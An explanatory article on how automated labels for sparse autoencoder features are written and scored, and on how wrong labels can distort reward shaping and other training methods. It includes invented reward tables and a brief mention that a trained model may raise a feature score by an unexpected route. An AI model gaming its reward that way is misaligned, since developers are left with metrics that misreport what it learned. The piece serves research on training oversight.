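# How reliable are automated feature labels when they decide what a model is rewarded or penalized for?

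## How does a feature's label come to decide what a model is rewarded for?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to study a large one. It takes the numbers that a language model computes while processing text and represents them with a few active units out of many thousands. Researchers call these units features or latents. One feature may be active mostly on apologies, another on bullet points or a particular programming language. There are too many features for people to study them all, so developers have another language model write a short description of each one, called the feature's label.

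Some training methods let a developer read through feature labels, pick out features that sound good or bad, and reward or penalize the model according to how active those features are. A wrong label, which would otherwise do little harm beyond misleading its reader, can then cause the model to learn the wrong thing.

### Activations, features and labels

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model then produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, the list has 2,048 entries. Individual entries are hard to interpret because each tends to help represent many unrelated things.

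A sparse autoencoder has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing such networks, write the basic version as

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, and $\mathbf{f}$ is a much longer list with one entry per feature. The autoencoder learns the matrices $W$ and vectors $\mathbf{b}$, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, using only the features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active, plus a constant.

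Training minimizes

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\gamma\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the feature values, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily to penalize that sum. The network therefore does best when it reconstructs each activation from few features, which is why it is called "sparse". Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest values. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a method for training reasoning models, uses one of these designs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its autoencoder has 65,536 features, 32 for every entry of the activation, and on average eight are active at any token. A feature's value at a token is its activation strength, which is zero at almost every token.

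This procedure doesn't name the features. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, defines a feature as a number that helps represent an input, and a concept as something with a description in ordinary language. At five minutes per feature, a person would need about 5,500 hours to describe those 65,536 features, or more than two and a half years of full-time work on one layer of one small model. The autoencoders in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are larger still. A language model therefore writes the descriptions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) explains that the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, are inferred from the texts on which each feature is most active.

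### Rewards, preference pairs and the KL penalty

A reward is a number that represents how desirable a response is. In training, the model usually writes responses, a reward model or another grader scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but not the helpfulness or tone of a response, so developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The chosen and rejected responses form a preference pair. Developers then fit a network, called a reward model, to many such pairs so that the gap between the rewards it gives two responses predicts which one people will prefer. Under the usual formula, equal rewards mean even odds, and a gap of one point means that people pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.

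A model trained only to maximize this number tends to go wrong, so developers add a penalty for drifting. They measure how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a saved copy, the reference model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree completely. Training then maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the model being trained may collapse into repeating one high-reward answer.

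Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that paper introduced, has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. For each preference pair, it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model, and it makes larger updates for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the model's own probabilities, compared with the reference model's, can serve as the reward. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this makes training simpler and more stable.

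Neither method records why one response is better. If the chosen responses are more accurate and also contain more bold type, training pushes the model toward both. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the reward as many separate judgments compressed into a single number. Features are attractive because they seem to offer a way to separate those judgments and label each one.

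### One feature, from text to training update

*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to write better labels, examines feature 1943. This feature is active on text about the programming language Dart, especially names in Dart code such as "package:flutter". When the model reads such text, the encoder turns the model's activation into feature values, and the value for feature 1943 is high.

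The Neuronpedia label for this feature is much broader, roughly "web development instructions". That label is understandable, since people build web applications with Dart. But the feature did not activate on texts that a language model wrote to match the label, while it activated strongly on texts written to match the narrower description.

Suppose now that a team wants its coding assistant to give more practical help with websites. Somebody searches the labels, finds feature 1943 and decides to reward it. The team needs one score $s$ per response, so it takes, say, the feature's highest activation strength anywhere in the response. It picks a weight $\lambda$ and adds the weighted score to the ordinary reward $r$:

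$$r' = r + \lambda s$$

This is reward shaping. With invented numbers and $\lambda = 0.5$, two responses to a question about a contact form might compare like this:

| Response | Ordinary reward | Feature score | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to build the form in HTML | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Answers in Dart, which the user did not ask for | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The useful answer gets a higher ordinary reward, but the Dart answer gets a higher shaped reward, so the update makes the Dart answer more likely. After thousands of prompts, the assistant offers Dart code to people who want a web page. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves in this direction but doesn't correct the direction.

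In this story the error came in with the label. It can also come in earlier or later:

- At the encoder, the feature itself may be ragged. Karvonen and colleagues describe a typical case in which a feature for words starting with S is active on 95% of them and silent on an arbitrary 5%, because other features have absorbed those words. The autoencoder may also miss part of the activation. For a larger Qwen model, Zhao and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between activation and reconstruction, where 1 would mean an identical direction.
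- At the label, the description may be too broad, as with feature 1943, or simply false. *SAEExplainer* has an example of that too: a feature with the label "third-person singular verbs" is in fact active on the word "Hates" in film titles.
- At the decision, a person may read a true label and still choose badly. "Refusal" sounds like a safety feature, but Bhalla and colleagues point out that a dataset which rewards refusals to dangerous requests is a very different thing from one which rewards refusals to ordinary requests for advice. The label alone doesn't distinguish them.
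- At the score and the weight, taking the maximum over a response treats one stray token like a whole page on the subject, and a large $\lambda$ can drown out the ordinary reward.
- At the update, the model may raise its score by an unexpected route, or change other traits that tend to occur along with the rewarded one.

This list raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the feature is real, meaning it picks out something definite in the model's activations; whether its label is true; and whether training on it has the effect the developers intended. Feature 1943 looks real, but its label is poor, and that alone would keep the training imagined above from having its intended effect. Training can also fail in this way when the feature is well defined and its label is true.

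### Four ways to act on a chosen feature

Reward shaping is one of four methods that Bhalla and colleagues bring under a single scheme. All four can make a model less likely to pick up an unwanted concept, and some can also strengthen a wanted one.

- Change the reward. Developers subtract $\lambda s$ to discourage a concept, or add it to encourage one. SARM, the system in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), builds the reward model itself on sparse features.
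- Filter the data. Developers remove or downweight the tokens, passages or whole examples in which the concept accounts for the preference.
- Steer or ablate activations during training. Steering adds the concept's direction to the activations, so that the concept is already present and the model has less reason to learn it. Concept ablation fine-tuning deletes the direction instead.
- Explain the concept away in the prompt. During training the prompt openly asks for the unwanted trait, so the model can attribute the trait to the request. Developers then drop that instruction when people use the model. The name for this is inoculation prompting.

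The first three methods need some way to measure the concept, such as a sparse autoencoder feature, or a direction or classifier that researchers derive from examples. Inoculation prompting needs only a description in words. If a developer takes that description from a feature's label, any mistake in the label goes straight into the training prompt, and the process never uses the feature's actual behaviour.

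### What the label does in each method

All these methods may involve features, and papers about them usually print the features' labels, but this is little indication of how much a method depends on the labels. Labels can play three different roles.

Some methods use selection by label, meaning that a feature's label, or a person's reading of the feature, determines what to act on. The imagined team with its web-development feature worked this way. So does SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues, although it edits a model that has already finished training. According to *Follow the Features* (2026), people using SHIFT judge which features are irrelevant to a task and remove them. SHIFT is typically used on a classifier that should recognize a person's profession but has also picked up on gender, so someone has to recognize which features represent gender.

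In other methods, a statistical comparison chooses the feature, and any label only describes it afterwards. *Follow the Features* ranks features automatically and then selects training examples that represent the top ones. *SteerRM* (2026) finds formatting features in a reward model by comparing pairs of responses that differ in format, and then suppresses those features. A wrong label on a feature chosen this way wouldn't change the choice. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses labels only for analysis. A language model sorts them into seven categories, such as persona, structure and code, to show which kinds of feature the study found. A wrong label there can put a feature in the wrong category, but it doesn't alter the model.

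The distinction between choosing features and describing them is not always clear. The pipeline of Bhalla and colleagues uses statistics to find groups of features that separate chosen from rejected responses. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then writes a description of each group, and a person reads it and decides whether the model should learn that behaviour. This guarantees that the candidate groups are related to the preference data, which a search through labels cannot guarantee. The decision to encourage or discourage a behaviour still depends partly on a machine-written description, but the person can also look at the underlying examples in the same interface, and the researchers did so by hand.

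Finally, there are methods in which the label plays no part in training at all. SAEPO is a clear case.

### SAEPO: credit without labels

SAEPO builds on a common way to train models on mathematics, in which the model writes eight solutions to a question and a program checks each final answer. In the standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a solution's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the solution receives the same credit, so a filler word in a correct solution gets as much as the decisive step.

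Zhao and colleagues add credit that varies from token to token. They first divide the eight solutions into correct and incorrect ones. A sparse autoencoder, which stays fixed throughout, turns the activation at every token into feature values. For each token, the method then compares those values with the values at all the tokens in the other solutions to the same question, giving the closest matches the most weight. This produces one similarity score for each of the other solutions. The average over the correct solutions is $s_t^{+}$, the average over the incorrect ones is $s_t^{-}$, and the token's score is

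$$S_t=\rho\,(s_t^{+}-s_t^{-})$$

A token scores high if its features resemble those in correct solutions more than those in incorrect ones. The factor $\rho$ reduces the score when the group is lopsided: it is 1 for four correct and four incorrect solutions, and 0.25 for seven against one. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, there is nothing to compare and the method adds no credit. After rescaling the scores across the batch to $\hat S_t$, the method adds them to the ordinary credit:

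$$A_t=A^{\text{out}}+\alpha\,\hat S_t$$

Zhao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2. This calculation doesn't use the features' labels, so changing or removing them would not affect the training run.

SAEPO works reasonably well. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it averaged 39.3% accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for plain GRPO (both means of three runs with different random seeds). When the researchers reversed the sign of the token scores in one run, accuracy fell to 25.5%, so the scores carry information about what helps. In a more direct test, a language model inserted a single error into a correct step, or repaired an incorrect one, and left the rest of the solution unchanged. The score of the edited tokens fell by an average of 0.58 standard deviations across 304 inserted errors and rose by 0.16 across 120 repairs.

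One comparison suggests that the method has little need for features people can name. The researchers replaced the sparse autoencoder with an ordinary one, whose units have no readable meaning, and trained both on the same solutions. The sparse version reached 40.1% and the ordinary version 38.5%, against 35.6% for plain GRPO in the corresponding run. Taken at face value, these single runs show that about two-thirds of the gain remains without readable units.

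Zhao and colleagues used feature labels only after training. They averaged the token scores for each feature and listed the features with the highest and lowest averages. On geometry problems, the highest-scoring features include ones labelled for spherical shapes and coordinate systems, and the lowest-scoring include ones labelled for conditionals, pronouns and punctuation. A wrong label in that list would mislead a reader about what the training favoured, but it wouldn't change the model.

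Without labels, no one has the chance to object to how credit is assigned before the update. The comparison gave "if" less credit in a geometry problem without anyone deciding that it should. The method is also still subject to the other errors in the chain. Its scores track the true chance of reaching a correct answer only if solutions with similar features also have similar chances of success, and Zhao and colleagues say that good reconstruction and sparsity don't establish this. Their editing experiment supports this assumption on average, for mathematics.

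### Why errors matter most when the label chooses

In SAEPO, the program that checks answers limits the effect of irrelevant features. A feature that has nothing to do with solving the problem will tend to appear about equally in correct and incorrect solutions, so its contribution will mostly cancel. But when a person picks a feature by its label and gives it a weight, the label is the only connection between what the person wants and what the training rewards. If the label is wrong, the feature still gets its full weight on every response.

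Searching by label also makes errors more common among the features people choose than among features in general. Suppose that ten features out of 65,536 concern deception, and that one label in a thousand mentions deception by mistake. A search for the word would then return about 65 wrong features along with the ten right ones, so most of the results would be wrong even though few labels contain this mistake. The proportion of wrong results rises as the concept gets rarer, and the concepts people most want to penalize may well be rare.

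The mistake can also go unnoticed unless somebody reads the responses. A team that rewards feature 1943 will probably watch the feature's average activation to see whether training is working. The average will go up, which will look like success to anyone who trusts the label "web development instructions".

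## How is a label written, and what do detection and fuzzing scores measure?

Labels such as the one on feature 1943 are written automatically. Software runs the language model under study over a large collection of text and records where each feature is active. A second language model, the explainer, reads some of those passages and writes a label. A scorer, which may be the same model as the explainer, then receives the label with new passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score. For most labels, this score is the main evidence that they are true.

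A score of 85% usually supports a much weaker claim than "the label is right 85% of the time", because a feature is rare in ordinary text but common in the test.

### How the procedure began

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They worked on neurons, the individual units of a network, before sparse autoencoders were in wide use. For each neuron of GPT-2, an early and fairly small model, they showed GPT-4 passages on which the neuron was active and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of further passages. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activation.

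Many neurons are active in several unrelated settings, and no short label fits those neurons well. Sparse autoencoders were meant to help, but they brought many more units to label, and predicting a value for every token is expensive. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline. That pipeline grew into the open-source library Delphi, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Much of the later work on labels either uses Delphi or copies its tests.

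### From text to label

Paulo and colleagues ran their models over 10 million tokens of web text, in 256-token passages, and stored every feature's activation strengths. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, on average 30% of a layer's features activated at most 200 times, and 15% never activated. When the text was closer to the autoencoder's training text, only 1% never activated. What a label covers therefore depends on the text used to collect activations. A feature that matters mainly in conversations with an assistant may get its label from the few web pages that activate it.

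For each feature, the software then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens. It puts double angle brackets around the active tokens and lists their strengths underneath. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the brackets enclose the idiom "over the moon", with strengths of 5, 6 and 9 for its three words. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, must briefly describe what the passages have in common. Under the prompt's instructions, it may ignore uninformative examples but must not list several possible interpretations. These instructions are sensible for getting a readable label, but they push the explainer towards one theme when a feature has two.

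The passages are only 32 tokens long, or about two sentences, and Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer text. They leave those features for later work, but a developer who wants to reward patience or candour may well be looking for one.

Other choices made less difference. Listing the activation strengths raised scores slightly. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't raise scores significantly, and in EleutherAI's early trials it led to vaguer labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored little better than Llama's, and both scored about the same as labels a person wrote. These models are from 2024, and newer explainers such as SAEExplainer are trained specifically to write labels.

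### Which passages the explainer sees

The choice of passages matters more. Researchers can show the explainer only the passages that activate the feature most, a random sample of all passages that activate it, or an equal number from each tenth of its activation range.

Paulo and colleagues give one example where sampling from the whole range, rather than only the top passages, improved the label and one where it made the label worse. The first feature is active on the word "buffer" and its relatives. From the top passages, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. From the whole range, it added colloquial uses such as "buff" and the television character Buffy. The wider label was less elegant but more accurate, scoring 0.93 on detection against 0.74 for the narrow one. The second feature's top passages were plainly about food, often leftovers,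 and the label they produced scored 0.89. The mixed sample led the explainer to a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

On average, labels scored better when their example passages were sampled from the whole activation range. Part of this advantage comes from the test, which also draws equally from all ten parts of the range. But that kind of test is the relevant one for reward shaping, because a reward that adds up a feature's activation over a response also counts weak activations. Labels written from the top passages, as Neuronpedia's are, may not describe most of the activations that such a reward counts.

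### The scores

Nearly all the scores treat a label as a classifier, a rule that sorts passages by whether they should activate the feature. A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad. It covers every active passage, so it has high recall, but it also covers many inactive ones, so it has low precision. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall because it misses the passages where "stop" follows "won't".

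**Detection.** The scorer reads the label and five unmarked passages at a time, and answers 1 or 0 for each: does this passage activate the feature? In the standard test there are 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 inactive ones. If $y_i$ is the true answer for passage $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is the scorer's, the detection score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]$$

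that is, the share of passages that the scorer gets right.

In **fuzzing**, each passage has some tokens in brackets, and the scorer judges whether every bracketed token fits the label. In some passages the brackets enclose the tokens on which the feature is active, and in others they enclose tokens on which it is inactive. The score is again the share of correct answers.

In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts an activation strength for each token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true strengths. EleutherAI points out that this method favours recall. A scorer given the label "the word stop" could mark every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation.

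**Embedding scoring** uses a small model to turn the label and each passage into vectors, then ranks the passages by how closely their vectors point in the label's direction. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a random passage that activates the feature ranks above a random one that doesn't. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

In **surprisal** scoring, a language model reads each passage twice, once after the label and once after a stock description, "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should make active passages easier to predict without changing how predictable inactive ones are. This score is also an AUROC.

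**Intervention scoring** measures what the feature does to the model's output. Researchers boost the feature while the model writes, then measure how much more probable a scorer finds the label after reading that text than after reading ordinary text. This method suits output-centric features, which the other scores handle badly. Paulo and colleagues found one, with a detection score of 0.6, that makes the model write words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the text that activates it.

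As a baseline, labels assigned to features at random had a median score of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing. The pipeline's own labels had medians of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, and the middle half scored between roughly 0.65 and 0.85. Half the passages in the test are active, and with a typical label the scorer is wrong on about one passage in four.

### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed five of these scores for the same 800 labels. Detection and fuzzing scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.73, which compares only how the labels rank, and a Pearson correlation of 0.74, which uses the scores themselves. The table gives Spearman values. The human ratings come from a separate exercise with 81 labels and 700 passages. The costs are for Llama 3.1 70B, except for the embedding score, which uses a much smaller model.

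| Score | Correlation with detection | Correlation with fuzzing | Correlation with people's ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | – | 0.73 | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | – | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.60 | $3,600 or more |
| Embedding | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.32 | about $50 |
| Surprisal | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.34 | not given |

Fuzzing resembles simulation, since both depend on finding the right token. Detection is closer to the embedding and surprisal scores, which depend on recognizing the right kind of passage. Human ratings favour fuzzing, but the raters judged how well a label described the passage in front of them, which is a weak check on labels that are too broad.

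A label can help a scorer judge marked tokens but not whole passages. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B has a label that begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and mentions a formal or descriptive tone. The label scores 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The feature activates on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because…". When brackets enclose that "is", the scorer can recognize it as a linking verb and answers correctly. Without brackets, the label is almost no help, because most English passages contain a linking verb. The scorer rejected passages that activated the feature and accepted one that did not, which ended "is better in the long run".

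Suppose a developer rewards this feature, hoping to make the model's style more formal. The model would earn the reward for certain uses of "is", but the label doesn't specify which ones. The developer couldn't tell this from the fuzzing score of 0.9. Detection is more relevant to a reward on whole responses, because the developer needs to know which responses will earn it.

In the first version of fuzzing, EleutherAI also found, on individual features, that the scorer was good at accepting correct brackets but rejected almost none of the wrong ones, even though the software had placed those at random. A stronger scorer may do better. Users of the score should still check the two kinds of error separately, because a scorer that accepts everything has perfect recall.

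### What 85% accuracy means for a rare feature

Take a feature that is active in 0.5% of passages, and a label with which the scorer catches 85% of active passages and wrongly flags 15% of inactive ones. On a balanced test it gets 85% right. In 100,000 ordinary passages the same rates give these counts:

| | Scorer: fits the label | Scorer: does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 425 | 75 | 500 |
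| Feature silent | 14,925 | 84,575 | 99,500 |

The scorer says that 15,350 passages fit the label, and the feature is active in 425 of them, or 2.8%. In general, if $p$ is the share of passages in which the feature is active, $h$ the share of those that the scorer catches, and $f$ the share of inactive passages that it flags, then

$$P(\text{active}\mid\text{fits the label})=\frac{hp}{hp+f(1-p)}$$

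The assumed rate of 0.5% is high for most features. Paulo and colleagues report that most are active in less than 0.1% of the text they used, and at a rate of 0.1% the result falls from 2.8% to 0.6%.

The two errors affect training differently. Training rewards the feature's activation, whether or not the text matches the label. The 14,925 passages in the lower left of the table match the description but receive no reward, so a model that did exactly what the developer intended would mostly go unrewarded. If the feature is penalized instead, most of the unwanted behaviour goes unpenalized. The 75 passages in the upper right are rewarded without matching the description. They make up 15% of the rewarded passages, and rewarding them teaches the model behaviour that nobody chose.

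Some of these errors may come from the scorer rather than the label, because a weak model can misread a good description. The rates will also differ in training, where prompts are often about one subject. If the feature is active in 30% of responses and the error rates stay the same, it is active in about 71% of the responses that fit the label.

But the error rates probably won't stay the same. The inactive passages in a standard test are random, which makes them easy to reject. If a feature is active on "stop" after "don't", a random inactive passage will rarely contain "stop", so a scorer using the broad label will rarely have the chance to wrongly mark one as active. Paulo and colleagues make the same point and suggest taking harder passages from similar features, whose decoder directions are close together. They cite earlier work in which a significant share of labels failed to distinguish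 such features. A detection test also scores one feature at a time, so several features can have the same label and all score well.

Small samples are another problem. If the scorer flags 1% of inactive passages instead of 15%, the 2.8% in the example becomes 30%. If it flags 0.1%, it becomes 81%. A test with 100 inactive passages can't reliably distinguish these two rates, because it would produce an average of one false alarm at 1% and a tenth of one at 0.1%. Finding out whether a reader can trust the label on ordinary text would take thousands of inactive passages.

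### SAEBench's fourteen passages

SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues) includes an interpretability score based on detection, but its test is much smaller, with 14 passages per label. Two are among the passages that activate the feature most strongly, two are sampled in a way that favours strong activation, and ten are random. GPT-4o mini reads the label and the shuffled passages and picks those it predicts will activate the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this score average precision in its main text, but the formula it gives is accuracy, the number of right answers divided by 14.

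A scorer that always answers "none" therefore gets 10 out of 14, or 71%, if no random passage activates the feature. That will be true of most rare features. But a passage counts as active if the feature exceeds 1% of its maximum strength at any token, so a feature that is often weakly active will be active in some random passages too. If three of the ten random passages are active, the same scorer gets only 50%.

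For a rare feature, then, 71% is what a useless label can earn, and each passage is worth seven points. Two very different labels can both reach 12 out of 14:

| Label | Strongly active passages found (of 4) | Random passages rejected (of 10) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless, scorer answers "none" | 0 | 10 | 71% | 50% |
| Too narrow | 2 | 10 | 86% | 75% |
| Too broad | 4 | 8 | 86% | 90% |

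Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages. EleutherAI used it in its first detection test, which had the opposite imbalance, with 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones, so answering "active" every time would have scored 71% in plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy exposes the useless label in the table, but it doesn't solve the problem of rare features. The broad label scores 90% even though the scorer flags a fifth of all random text.

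SAEBench is designed to compare autoencoders, not to certify labels. It averages scores across 1,000 features, and if two autoencoders' features are about equally rare, the points that don't depend on label quality are about the same for both. Averaging also removes most of the noise. At 85% accuracy, a score from 14 independent passages has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, while an average across 1,000 such scores has one of about 0.3. The benchmark can therefore reliably show that features from sparse autoencoders are easier to label than neurons, as Karvonen and colleagues found. But a developer putting a weight on one feature has only that feature's 14 passages, so the score is much noisier.

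### High scores for models that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score shows that a feature reflects something the model has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. One version was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each autoencoder and to compute fuzzing scores for the labels, measured as AUROC.

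For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. But the scores fell close to guessing in a control where the researchers replaced each token with fresh random noise, so that the same word produced a different input each time. This suggests that the random models needed only a consistent input for each word to score above guessing.

The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about the current word. An autoencoder can use this to form a feature that is active on one word. The explainer labels the feature with that word, and the label gets a high score because it is accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. It tended to stay concentrated on one or a few tokens in the random models, while in the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would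 expect if later layers represent more abstract things.

Heap and colleagues stress that their result is about average scores and that trained models may well contain features of a kind random ones lack. The scores separated trained from random models somewhat better when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in single-layer models. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on one layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using their detection test. The trained model scored only slightly higher on interpretability but much higher on other tests, such as whether a single feature can identify a person's profession or the language of a text. Karvonen and colleagues write on the project's website that trained models score significantly higher in general, which is right for most of their tests but overstates the difference on interpretability.

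So the replies are a stronger defense of sparse autoencoders than of the score. A high fuzzing or detection score is evidence that a label is true, but it doesn't establish whether the feature represents anything beyond a particular word. That matters for training. If a feature labeled "expressions of gratitude" actually activates on the token "thanks", the label may score well on ordinary text, but rewarding the feature will teach the model to write "thanks".

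### Scoring a feature without a label

When a label scores badly, the explainer may have written a poor label, or the feature may have no clear pattern to describe. To separate these causes, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test the feature without a label. Their main method is intruder detection, in which a judge, either a person or a language model, sees five passages and has to find the one that does not activate the feature at all. The other four activate it at about the same strength. Brackets mark the active tokens in those four, and random tokens in the intruder are bracketed so that it doesn't stand out. A judge who guesses is right 20% of the time.

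The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of the range. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at about 0.85. Claude did slightly worse than the researchers, which is some reassurance that it wasn't relying on patterns people can't see.

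Comparing the intruder result with a detection score helps show whether the problem lies in the feature or its label. If the judge easily finds the intruder but the label does poorly at detection, the feature has a pattern that the label misses, so a better explainer could help. If the judge can't find the intruder, a new label probably won't help. Paulo and Belrose found that the language model's intruder scores correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores, so the methods overlap but aren't interchangeable.

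They also tried a version that needs less compute, in which a small embedding model checks whether active passages resemble one another. Its scores were close to chance except for the strongest activations, presumably because the small model processes the whole passage and gives little weight to the bracketed token.

Intruder detection doesn't use a label, so it can't show that one is true. It would probably also give high scores to a feature that is active on a single word, whether the model is random or trained. The evidence comes from 56 features of a very small model, with the test's inventors as the human judges, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about the models developers train today. Its best use is as an early filter, before anyone works on a label's wording.

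### Do better labels mean more useful features?

A developer rewards a feature to change what the model does, but interpretability scores don't measure that change. The closest large study is about steering finished models as they write. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three models from Google and Alibaba, using five autoencoder designs and six levels of sparsity. For each autoencoder, they averaged the SAEBench interpretability scores and the steering scores of the same 100 features. A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appeared, whether the text still followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

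Interpretability and steering scores were weakly correlated, with a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.298. In about 65% of pairs, the autoencoder whose features were more interpretable was also better for steering, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and was absent or slightly negative among the least sparse. Steering was generally poor, with average scores from 0.13 to 0.17 out of a possible 2.

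Many features hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues looked for those that do. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed. Using only the features that caused large changes raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328. An autoencoder's improvement showed no clear correlation with its interpretability score (−0.07). The researchers conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the features that steer best.

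That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The −0.07 correlation is with percentage improvement, not with how well the selected features steer. An autoencoder that steers badly at the start has more room for a large percentage gain. The more interpretable autoencoders started somewhat higher, which alone would tend to lower the correlation. The study also compares whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether a feature with a label score of 95% is a better choice than one with 75% in the same autoencoder.

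Across individual features in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative relation between fuzzing scores and intervention scores. Some features, such as the "reputation" feature, are hard to describe by the text that activates them but easy to describe by their effects. A developer who discarded every label with a detection score under 0.7 would lose the label for that feature.

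Steering writes a feature into the model's activations, while reward shaping reads the feature and trains the model to raise or lower it, without specifying how. A feature with no effect on the output can still be a good measure of what a response contains, so weak steering doesn't rule it out for use in a reward. For that use, the developer needs to know how often the feature and its label agree on the responses the model writes during training, and a score from random web text is a poor substitute.

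## How often are labels wrong, and in what ways?

A detection or fuzzing score measures how well a second language model can use a label, so someone has to compare the label with the feature to find out whether it is right. Parkhamchuk and Payne did this for 50 labels, in work posted on the forum LessWrong after a research programme in autumn 2025. They judged 19 of the labels (38%) inadequate. Only two of those were plainly false. The others had faults of scope, wording or omission, some of which would do far more damage in training than others.

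### An audit of 50 labels

The labels came from Delphi, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. They described the first 50 features of an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Parkhamchuk and Payne had a human label for each feature as a comparison, and they expected five things of a good label:

- It accounts for most of the feature's activations.
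- It takes one or two short sentences.
- It holds up against edge cases and weaker activations.
- It has clear boundaries.
- If the feature has a clear effect on the model's output, it describes that effect.

A label that missed any of these counted as a failure, and each failure went into one of four groups.

| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Feature 20: long lists of tokens that leave out a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
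| Effect on output not recognized | 7 | Feature 11: describes the activating text, though the feature anticipates a word related to applications |
| False | 2 | Feature 36: "short substrings", though the feature is active on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Feature 44: 89 words listing weekdays and time ranges, for a feature about dates and times in formal event announcements |

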